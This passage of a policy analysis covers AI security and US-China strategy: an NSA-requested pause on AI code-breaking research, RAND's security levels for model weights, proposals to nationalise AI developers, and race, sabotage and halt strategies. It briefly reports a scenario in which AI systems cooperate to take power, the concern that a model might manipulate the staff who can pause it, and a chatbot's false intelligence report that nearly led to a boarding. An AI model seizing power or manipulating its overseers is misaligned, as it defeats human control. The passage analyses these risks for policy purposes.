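| Containment | The NSA asked for a pause and drafted rules afterwards | Improvised |
| Public warning | Officials gave mixed messages on 2 December and a coordinated one on 5 December | Improvised; the NSA went public sooner than the companies expected |
| Recovery | Governments and companies sped up the move to new encryption | Prepared, for a different danger |

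The best piece of planning, shown in the last row, had little to do with AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology published its first quantum-resistant cryptographic standards in 2024 because a future quantum computer might break older cryptography. When AI found weaknesses in the older cryptography first, the replacement was already available. Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore move up their own migration from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems sooner.

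The arrangements of May and June also helped, though it is hard to say how much. They had given the NSA a formal role in assessing models and accustomed the companies to dealing with the government before a release. But none of them covered what the NSA wanted in this case, which was to stop a line of research. The order deals with access to models, so the agency had to rely on a request.

The government's requests to companies worked, or mostly worked, in favourable conditions. The companies had come forward, officials had months to respond, and no AI system was acting on its own. Altman said on a podcast on 6 December that encryption was a special case in which the government was right to decide how the work was done. A company that disagreed could have refused the NSA's request, which had no legal force.

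### Turning the request into rules

The NSA has since shared proposed rules with AI companies. According to Geo News, people in the industry might need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency might be the first to see any significant code-breaking result. The rules could also limit how commercial customers use AI for cryptography. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. The Commerce Department has traditionally controlled the spread of American cryptography.

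If the government does require clearances, these would be its tightest restrictions on cryptography since the 1990s, when it tried to control the use and export of strong encryption and eventually failed. Many researchers at American AI companies are foreign and would need exemptions to keep access to the work. The government could also classify some cryptographers' results and bar them from reading their own work.

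Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, described the plan as nationalising encryption research, though the plan falls far short of proposals for the state to run AI development. He expects it to fail because foreign companies would continue the same research. The joint statement similarly cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

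The reported dates support the sceptics. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. If Anthropic stopped in mid-October, a Chinese developer that far behind would reach the same point in mid-January, even if it stole nothing. Anthropic and OpenAI are hurrying to move their own systems, but expect to finish up to five months after that, and slower organisations will take longer.

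This calculation may be too pessimistic, because the 90 days refer to models in general and China has much less compute to use for an attack. A pause could also keep thieves from getting a detailed method while defenders protect their most important systems. But it can give defenders only limited time, and a longer pause would stop American researchers from finding the next weakness first.

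## Proposals to secure AI companies or bring them under government control

The NSA's draft rules for cryptography research would let the government decide who may work on one dangerous subject inside private companies. Other proposals cover far more of what AI companies do. The mildest would offer companies advice on protecting their models from theft, and the most drastic would merge the frontier developers into a single national project.

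### Securitization

International relations scholars use the term securitization for the political step that makes such measures possible. Ole Wæver coined the term, and in 1998 he, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. A president or someone else with authority declares a threat to the survival of something people value, such as the state. The attempt succeeds only if the audience accepts the claim. The speaker can then break rules that would otherwise apply, for example by keeping a programme secret or seizing property.

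Securitization theory does not determine whether a threat is real. Chinese theft of an American model could be a serious danger, and officials could still exaggerate it to escape scrutiny. A security policy also does not have to involve securitization. If Congress openly debates and passes a rule on how companies store their models, that is ordinary regulation. The Pentagon's AI strategy comes closer to what Wæver meant, since it calls for officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", as Kraus (2026) reports in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*.

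### Security levels for model weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Running a model also costs far less than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, while running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to an armed break-in. It then defined five security levels by the attackers that each should usually stop:

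| Level | Attackers | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Narrow, monitored ways of using the weights |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors |
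| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of defence |

SL4's hardware limits on outgoing data work because models are much larger than their answers. Suppose a model takes up 2 terabytes and its servers can send out only 1 megabyte a second. That is enough for more than 100,000 words of text a second, but a thief who took over the whole connection would need about 23 days to steal the model. Skilled intruders often go undetected for longer than that. With a limit 100 times lower, the theft would take more than six years, but the servers could send fewer than 2,000 words a second, too few for a popular service. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this trade-off. Some considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would badly hamper legitimate users without stopping thieves.

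They disagreed even more about the highest levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Companies do not publish their security levels. Security researcher Lisa Thiergart estimated in an undated talk, *Security*, that most AI labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. If so, they could not reliably keep out a foreign intelligence agency. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that competition won't fix this, because a company bears only part of the harm if someone steals its model, and one that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that do not.

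Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* with help from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. They want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The draft requires a network with no outside connections, containing "weight enclaves" that run only approved code. It is mainly intended for companies close to fully automating AI research. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so if both dates are right, the protection will arrive at least several months after the model for which it is most needed.

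Congress has taken a first step with section 6601 of the fiscal 2026 defence act, which became law in December 2025. It requires the NSA's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. The NSA knows how such states attack because it does similar work itself. But the guidance does not oblige companies to spend anything, so section 6601 addresses their lack of knowledge but neither of the two problems Nevo identified.

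### Contracts, vetting and part-ownership

Section 1513 of the same act has more force. Kraus notes that it requires security standards for the AI technologies the Pentagon adopts, and that these will become requirements in the relevant contracts. Companies that don't want the Pentagon's business can ignore the standards, which are meant to reduce risks to the Pentagon rather than to secure every powerful model.

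Even perfect protection for model weights would leave other secrets exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the methods and know-how that improve models, which an employee can sometimes pass on in a brief conversation. The hardware limits that protect weights can't prevent this, so companies have to decide which people to trust with the know-how.

In a draft, Thiergart and colleagues propose vetting staff in five tiers, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring for those with more access. Employees in the top tier would work in pairs in the most sensitive areas and accept restrictions on their next job. The draft describes this as the best that private companies can do and leaves open whether it is enough. Nevo wants government agencies to develop the screening, possibly with exemptions from employment law, and cites the rules for nuclear power plants as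 a precedent.

Nevo also proposes highly secure data centres that the government would own and run in partnership with companies, as it does with the Energy Department's national laboratories. The government would control the buildings and who enters them, but companies could still own the models inside. Small pilot sites would come first and could be used in an emergency to secure a model that turned out to be dangerous after training. The full programme would cost tens of billions of dollars.

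Part-ownership would also give officials influence over business decisions. In June 2025 the US government obtained a "golden share" in US Steel, which lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving production abroad. Officials could use a similar veto to stop an AI developer from selling itself to foreigners or releasing a model's weights. In August 2025 the government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. An ordinary stake of this kind would suit an AI developer less well, because the government would profit from the growth of a company whose safety it was supposed to police.

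Full nationalisation, in which the state takes over a company outright, faces higher legal barriers. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026, the Pentagon tried to use its buying power to get broader use of an AI company's model, rather than to secure AI against theft or accidents. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful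 purposes. When talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two legal authorities, and the company challenged the designation in two courts.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin struck down one supply chain risk designation of Anthropic as "unlawful retaliation", Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Under the ruling, the Pentagon could stop buying Claude, but the government could not order all federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic or tell military contractors to drop unrelated business with it. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) summarises the principle that a customer may reject a supplier's terms but may not use other powers to punish the supplier for them.

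A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, two to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to treat the continued use of Claude in its systems as a security risk covered by law. The ruling supports restrictions on the use of Claude by the armed forces and by contractors in their Pentagon work. The panel delayed the ruling's effect, and Anthropic was considering a further appeal.

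The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic resembles gradual control in its methods, since officials used a contract and then a security label to pressure a private developer. But the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on the technology, whereas most advocates of state control want more. Its main sanction, excluding the company, also left officials with less influence over Claude than the contract had given them. Together with the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June, the dispute suggests that officials already have considerable power to restrict a developer's business but much less to direct its research.

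### A government-led project

The best-known prediction of a state project is in Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that a start-up could not keep superintelligence safe from Chinese spies and should not control something so powerful. He expected the companies to join more or less willingly, in an arrangement resembling defence contracting rather than literal nationalisation, and their core researchers to move to a secure site.

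In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It asked Congress to give AI, cloud and data-centre companies long-term funding and priority for supplies. This would give the government much less control than it had in the original Manhattan Project, in which the army directed the work and owned the results.

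*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines a project under direct government control without taking a position on whether to create one. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a president might be able to start it under the Defense Production Act by compelling companies to accept contracts and controlling the supply of computing resources. The companies would remain privately owned, but nobody outside the project would have enough compute for a frontier training run. She adds that lawyers dispute whether the act grants this much power, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

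She proposes seven safety features:

- urgent reporting of dangerous abilities;
- ways to pause the work;
- a board with binding authority;
- internal audits and a separate team to estimate risks;
- a division to track rivals and prepare for crises;
- research on verifying international agreements;
- limits on the use of AI to automate research.

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's pause procedure, a junior researcher who suspects an imminent danger tells a designated colleague, who halts the training run. The researcher might then have an hour to justify the halt to the compliance and risk teams. If the danger looks credible, the board and a senior official are told within several more hours, and the board decides whether to resume. Staff who authorise a halt have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it tries to manipulate them. When on-call staff at OpenAI looked at an alert in June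 2026, they advised that the test did not need to stop, but this procedure would have let a single worried colleague stop it anyway.

The board would also vote before training, after the first stage of training, before any internal use, and before giving a model new permissions. Each time, the technical team would have to show that going ahead was safe, and a supermajority would have to agree. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet make a conclusive safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so she expects pauses would be necessary. Such pauses are hard to combine with the commission's proposal, because a government that created a project to win a race would be under great pressure to overrule a board that kept stopping it.

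Trump launched the Energy Department's Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 and compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, but the two have little structure in common. The mission connects the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data so that researchers can build AI for work in fields such as energy and materials. AI companies take part through agreements that do not put their frontier research under federal command. The mission's stated purpose is scientific discovery rather than AGI, but it could give the department experience that would help it run Nevo's secure data centres.

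### Arguments over state control

Supporters of a single project argue first that it would reduce the risk of theft. To illustrate with invented figures, if six developers each had an independent 5% chance of losing their best model to a foreign state in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 26%. One well-guarded project should be able to lower that risk. But a successful thief would get the combined work of all six, and foreign agencies would concentrate their efforts on a single target. Government ownership doesn't guarantee security either. RAND points out that several US intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches.

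The safety argument for centralisation is stronger. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was pulling ahead. A single project could apply one set of limits without worrying about domestic rivals, but it would still have to worry about China, especially if Beijing responded with a crash programme. Centralisation therefore helps most if the American companies are mainly racing one another, and less if Washington believes that any pause would let China win.

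Accountability is an argument both for and against state control of AI companies. Voters can remove a president but not company executives, who answer to shareholders, so many people would prefer elected officials to decide how the armed forces use AI, even if they share Anthropic's worries about surveillance. But Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms and sue the government because it was a separate company with its own property. If the head of a government laboratory resigned in protest, the government would still have the model.

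A single project would also make an AI-enabled coup easier. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the board its own legal authority, which is better than relying on the president's goodwill. But the board would still depend on the executive branch to obey it, and a president who controlled the world's most powerful AI might refuse to.

Classified work would receive less outside scrutiny. METR published awkward findings about Anthropic in 2026, and researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have quit and spoken to reporters. In a secret project, publishing such findings or speaking to reporters could be a crime. Defenders of a project can reply that companies already redact much of what they release, and that inspectors with clearances might see more than METR does. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a channel for dissent in which a representative argues an employee's case so that the employee can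 stay anonymous. Federal law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", but she points out that this would be hard to prove for an AI risk that experts dispute.

A government project could struggle to recruit researchers. Foreign researchers might not get clearances, and others would dislike the secrecy or the lower pay. The project could get around the pay problem by keeping researchers on their companies' payrolls, but strict vetting would still exclude good people, and it would not stop every spy. Refugees from Europe were central to the Manhattan Project, which also employed Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who passed security checks and gave the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union.

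### RAND's eight scenarios

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) describe eight possible futures in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, written for RAND. They reviewed earlier research, drafted scenarios and revised them after 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers.

| Result | Several developers of AGI | One dominant developer or small group |
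|---|---|---|
| The United States gains | *Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads*: allies adopt AGI quickly and limit rivals' access | *The New '90s*: Washington controls development directly and builds a long lead |
| US rivals gain | *Cold War 2*: China draws level and an arms race follows | *Authoritarian Advantage*: AGI suits centralised rule, and China spreads its influence |
| Both lose power | *The Wild Frontier*: cheap or stolen AGI spreads to criminals and radicals | *The AGI Coup*: AI systems cooperate to take power |
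| AGI is halted | *The Corked Bottle*: an accident leads to a treaty that both powers evade | *Mushroom Cloud Computing*: China risks war to avoid falling behind |

Pavel and colleagues chose the scenarios for their impact, not their probability, so counting good and bad outcomes in each column would prove nothing. The right-hand column also includes scenarios without state control. In *The AGI Coup*, for example, a few hurried companies build the systems that take over. That scenario shows the danger of haste and weak safeguards, and a government project could have both problems.

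Only *The New '90s* clearly shows an American project succeeding. It assumes that AI helps attackers more than defenders, that researchers learn to control AGI, and that the United States can limit its spread to hostile states. It also puts foreign developers more than a year behind. In December 2026, Reuters reported an estimated gap of 90 days. Even a lead twice that long would be well short of what the scenario requires, and moving researchers to secure sites would use up some of it.

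The case for leaving development to several developers also relies on favourable assumptions. In *Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads*, defences keep pace with attacks, and wide access to AGI helps society protect itself. If attackers gain the advantage, the same wide access could lead to *The Wild Frontier*. Officials choosing between the two approaches would therefore need to know how quickly defenders can fix the weaknesses that AI finds, and whether the leading models will probably stay expensive to build.

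Stronger protection for weights is useful under either approach. It would reduce the risk of theft, which is one of the routes to *The Wild Frontier*, and a government project would need it too. It would help less if developers published their models or if AGI became cheap to build. Thiergart and colleagues warn that companies cannot add secure buildings and specialised chips at short notice, so a president who waited for an emergency to start a national project would have nowhere safe to put it.

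## Strategies for a US-China race to AGI

A government AGI project would need a strategy toward China. Washington could try to turn a lead into lasting dominance, threaten to sabotage any Chinese attempt to do the same, prepare to survive China reaching AGI first, or negotiate a halt. Researchers have published versions of all these strategies since 2024. They disagree mainly about how much the winner would gain and how dangerous hurrying would be.

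### What the winner would gain

In *Superpowers and AGI*, CNAS assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and describes five ways it could change the balance between the United States and China:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity;
- more influence over the world's information;
- new military capabilities;
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control;
- political effects that follow from AGI's arrival.

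To benefit from AGI, a country would have to find valuable tasks that AGI did more cheaply than the alternatives, and CNAS expects that this would sometimes be unworkable. Losing control of AGI could leave the winner of the race weaker than before.

CNAS also doubts that both countries are running the same race. It finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley. This view falls somewhere between that of Chan, who told Congress that China was not pursuing AGI, and that of Americans who assume China is trying to build it as fast as possible. Panellists at the Federation of American Scientists forum likewise cautioned against treating the competition as a simple or symmetric race.

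Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says Americans began to fear losing an AI race to China in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. It reports that US technology companies soon used this fear to resist regulation. The companies' motives are a reason to check whether the fear is justified, though they don't make it wrong.

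### A model of the race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reduce the problem to a game between two countries. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. They choose once, at the same time, without knowing the other's choice. One of them is certain to develop AGI. Four quantities determine what they should do:

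- *A* is the value to a country of getting AGI first.
- *B* is the value of coming second and adopting the AGI that the other country developed.
- *x* is the chance that a country comes first if it keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates. It is less than 0.5. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance.
- *c* is the expected cost of catastrophe, such as a war or an uncontrolled AI. Both countries bear it if either one accelerates.

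A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. It gains that much more of the first-mover advantage, *A* − *B*, but incurs *c*. Racing is therefore the dominant strategy, meaning the better choice whatever the rival does, when:

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

The analysis can leave out the rival's choice because a country always does better to accelerate if the other is already accelerating. Both countries will bear *c* anyway, so holding back would only lower its chance of winning.

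Suppose, with invented numbers, that *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.25. The left side of the formula is then 0.25 × 80 = 20. The countries race if *c* is 10, but they don't have to if it is 30:

| Choices | Payoffs if *c* = 10 | Payoffs if *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates | 70 for the racer, 30 for the other | 50 for the racer, 10 for the other |
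| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

When *c* is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma: each gains by racing whatever the other does, so both end up with 50 instead of the 60 they would get if both held back. When *c* is 30, neither country gains by racing if the other holds back, or by holding back if the other races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are then both stable, and the countries have to coordinate on restraint, which is better for both. With these numbers, a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress ways for each side to verify what the other is doing.

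Whether a race is inevitable depends as much on the prize as on the danger. Even if *c* is only 10, raising *B* from 20 to 70 lowers the left side to 7.5, and the race is no longer inevitable. Someone who shares Fearon's doubts about wonder weapons can therefore favour restraint without being especially worried about misaligned AI.

Abraham and colleagues also model a game with many rounds, in any of which AGI may arrive. The two countries can then sustain restraint by each threatening to race permanently if the other cheats, provided that both are better off before AGI arrives if they hold back than if they race. The threat weakens as AGI gets closer, because AGI may arrive before the cheater is punished. If METR's findings mean that AGI is near, the two governments have already lost some of the time when a deal would have been easiest to keep.

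The model assumes that both countries see the same risks and rewards, and that a second racer does not increase the danger. The second assumption favours racing. Suppose *c* is 30 when one country accelerates but 55 when both do. A country facing a racing rival would then get 5 by racing and 10 by holding back, so restraint would be better whatever the rival did. Nobody can measure these quantities, but the model shows what someone must believe to justify racing.

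### Racing for a decisive lead

The case for racing assumes that *A* is far greater than *B*, that the United States can get AGI first, and that it can turn its lead into power before China catches up. Under this strategy, Washington would speed up US developers and deny China chips and other technology. It would then use its advantage to deter China or dictate terms.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a US race to build superintelligence first would be self-defeating. If superintelligence gave its owner a decisive military advantage, and if states put survival first, China would have a strong reason to attack before the United States built it. Racing would also make a loss of control more likely, and the power gained from superintelligence could undermine democracy in the winning country. They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which both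 would prefer to cooperate but each will race if it doubts that the other will cooperate.

Abraham and colleagues treat the prize and the danger as independent, whereas Katzke and Futerman think that a bigger prize brings a bigger danger. This difference can determine whether racing is the dominant strategy. Because *x* is above zero, racing can never be dominant if *c* is at least half of *A* − *B*. If *x* is 0.25, a *c* of one quarter of *A* − *B* is enough to rule it out. Anyone who argues for racing because the prize is enormous therefore has to explain why the expected catastrophe would not grow with it.

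A supporter could reply that China might not notice in time or might not dare to attack a nuclear power. That would reduce the risk of war but not the risk of losing control. The American lead also looks short. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up within about six months if the United States paused alone, and the gap Reuters reported was even shorter. Either gap would leave little time to turn AGI into a decisive weapon.

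### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a way to stop anyone from winning such a race. It assumes that no great power would tolerate a rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence, because the rival could either lose control of the AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Other states would therefore sabotage the project. The threat of sabotage would deter any state from trying, much as mutually assured destruction deters nuclear attack. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

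The sabotage could range from covert operations that spoil training runs to physical attacks on data centres. In Abraham and colleagues' terms, it would raise *x* by making acceleration less likely to succeed. With *c* at 10, the gain from racing would fall from 20 to 8 if *x* rose from 0.25 to 0.4, which is enough to make restraint stable.

*Equilibrium Strategies*, the RAND paper that models a US-China race, offers some support for the idea that rivals would sabotage each other whether or not anyone adopted the doctrine. It finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome when the two countries interact only once. If they would sabotage each other anyway, it may be better to agree on limits beforehand. But the paper also finds that cooperation would produce the most economic growth.

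The RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr responded to the proposal the same month in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates their objections and adds an alternative.

Detecting a rival's progress is the hardest problem. Mazarr doubts that intelligence would be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Events since then support him, as even METR, working inside Anthropic, could not precisely measure the acceleration there.

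The risk of a mistaken attack would also accumulate over time. Rehman and colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". If, for example, each country had a 5% chance in any year of mistaking the other's ordinary progress for a bid for dominance and attacking, the chance of at least one mistaken attack over five years would be about 40%.

In his essay for RAND's collection with Perry World House, Mueller points out that a large missile strike would be obvious, but cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations might stay covert. American engineers might mistake sabotage of a training run for a software fault, in which case it would delay the project without deterring anyone. They might also blame China for a real software fault, and Washington might then retaliate for an attack that never happened.

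Deterrence also requires a credible threat. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Data centres are already military targets, as Iran bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. But damaging a few buildings in small neighbouring countries is much easier than disabling a nuclear power's AI industry.

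A defender of MAIM could answer that sabotage doesn't have to destroy an industry. When rivals are only months apart, a delay of a few months might be enough, and hacking could cause that delay more cheaply than missiles. This is a fair answer to the objection about targets, but states would still have to decide what would trigger an attack. It also does little to address another of Mazarr's points, that a country that reached superintelligence before the attack could block it. Leaders who expected sabotage would have a reason to hurry and to hide their work.

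Mazarr also thinks that MAIM gets the nuclear analogy backwards. The Cold War superpowers avoided war with each other because neither could escape retaliation by striking first, whereas MAIM would keep both sides constantly ready to strike first.

CNAS nevertheless wants officials to hold an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Jacob Stokes of CNAS has written that in an extreme case Washington should consider even strikes on Chinese data centres, while weighing the risk of a general war. An exercise would be an easy way to test Mazarr's objections, because participants would have to name the facilities, choose the weapons and say what evidence would be enough to justify a strike.

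### A false alarm at sea

An incident in spring 2026 shows how a mistaken belief about a rival can set military forces in motion. In a report for CNN, Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, described a document that circulated in the US armed forces during the war with Iran. It said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, sets out what happened, according to CNN:

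1. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report.
4. The military sent up aircraft, and two sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board.
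5. Officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the error and called off the operation.

CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not determine what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the region, did not immediately comment either. Two weeks after CNN's report, Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) still described the story as not independently verified, and its headline gave the wrong month for the episode.

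One of CNN's sources claimed that the incident nearly caused a war. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, goes further and says it could have led to human extinction. That would have required China to respond to a boarding with force and both governments to keep escalating, so a serious diplomatic crisis seems a more likely result.

Even so, the episode raises a problem for MAIM. A chatbot's mistake about a ship's cargo apparently looked like ordinary analysis because it came in a familiar format, though officials could check it against the original intelligence. An equally polished report that China was on the verge of superintelligence would be harder to disprove, because a laboratory's progress is harder to judge than a ship's cargo. Under MAIM, that report would be a reason to attack.

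### Preparing to come second

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a way to make losing the race less frightening. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering a rival's rapidly changing AI-enabled forces. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes and to leave leaders with as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it.

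In the model, Rideout raises *B*. If the United States expected to survive second place, it would have less reason to cut safety work or attack first, and China would have less to gain by attacking. But Abraham and colleagues assume that *B* is the same for both countries. If the United States alone became more resilient, China could still see second place as a disaster and keep racing. The United States could reassure China by sharing some of AGI's benefits, but CNAS recommends ensuring that American resources and technology do not aid China's AI development, a policy that makes second place worse for China.

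Rideout also offers limited protection against an AI that nobody controls. Better defences would help against such an AI, as they would against a hostile state, but a country cannot retaliate against it in the usual sense, and the threat of retaliation may not deter it.

Mazarr's alternative to MAIM also relies on resilience, but adds diplomacy. He calls it Resilient Equilibrium. It has four parts:

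- formal commitments by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI progress, with coordination on shared dangers such as AI-designed pathogens;
- better intelligence on Chinese AI programmes, accidents and misuse;
- enough investment in AI to avoid falling decisively behind;
- protection for AI facilities, infrastructure and society as a whole.

Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, at different speeds in different fields. If so, no single moment would let one country overpower the other, and the greater danger would be a series of separate accidents and attacks. He thought the first of these could come within months. The Hugging Face break-in that July fits his prediction.

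METR's findings fit it less well. Gradual progress can still be too fast for governments to keep up with if AI keeps speeding up its own research, and Mazarr concedes that crossing a single profound threshold could change his assessment.

Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing AI facilities to protect them, which conflicts with his suggestion of transparency to reassure China. A hidden data centre is safer from attack, but it would look the same as a secret bid for superintelligence. If both countries concealed their facilities, the intelligence that his plan relies on would get worse.

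Resilience can also backfire in the model. If better defences cut *c* from 30 to 15 while *B* stayed at 20, the gain from racing would exceed *c* and the countries would be back in a prisoner's dilemma. Each would get 45 instead of the 60 from joint restraint. If the same defences also raised *B* to 50, the gain would fall to 12.5 and restraint would remain stable. Governments that want stability therefore need to protect whoever comes second as well as reduce the harm from accidents.

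### How the slower country could win

Jackson argues that resilience helps a country compete in AI. American strategists have described the AI competition as five races: to develop AGI, to use AI in the economy, to dominate the global AI market, to apply AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and to avoid large-scale disaster. In Jackson's account, the opening sprint leads into a marathon, in which a country gains benefits from AI each year and loses some of them to accidents, misuse and disruption. The winner of the marathon is the country that accumulates the largest net benefit.

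Suppose, using invented figures, that one country gets AGI first and gains 100 a year from it but loses 40 a year to accidents and attacks. Its rival starts two years later, adopts AI more carefully, and gains 90 a year while losing 10. The first country nets 60 a year and the second nets 80, so the second country's total catches up eight years after the first country started and is larger from then on.

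Jackson expects frequent accidents based on the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that failures are inevitable in complex systems with tightly connected parts. Companies are adding AI agents to many such systems. In a 2026 Deloitte survey of businesses already using AI, only one in five reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents.

This argument works for the futures Jackson has in mind, which lie between great abundance and catastrophe. It fails if the leader can use its head start to cripple the follower, because eight years is then far too long to wait. It also depends on each country being able to limit its own losses. Jackson recognises that incidents may spread through infrastructure and supply chains. This would make resilience more valuable, but it would also expose a careful country to a careless rival's mistakes.

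### An agreement to halt

Scher and colleagues would stop the race altogether. They assume that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence and that nobody will learn in time. The coalition they propose would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, under an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China. The draft agreement sets two limits on training runs:

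| Computing operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² | Unrestricted |

People could keep using existing models. The upper limit on computing is strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times the permitted amount. Inspectors would need continuing physical access to chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant ways to show what a chip was doing. The coalition would use sanctions and visa bans against countries that refused to comply, and would disrupt their superintelligence projects as a last resort. This would keep a form of MAIM's sabotage, but with agreed rules about what justified it.

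Limits on computing would not be enough alone, because better methods get more out of the same chips. If efficiency tripled every year, a training run at the upper limit in two years would achieve as much as one using nine times the compute today. The agreement would therefore also ban research that advances toward superintelligence, and use interviews and whistleblowers to help enforce the ban. The research ban, the harder part of the plan, looks more important since METR's report, because extra compute did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic.

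Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up America's lead, risk exposing secrets and delay useful technology. They also say the political will for it does not exist. They want a global agreement because they estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, other countries would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI systems are so alike that inspectors would have to look deep into a country's economic and military secrets. In RAND's collection, they propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would instead make military AI recognisable, for example through watermarks or distinct hardware. Companies might join to keep access to government contracts and other valuable markets. The cartel would demand less than a halt, but it would not stop a civilian laboratory from building superintelligence.

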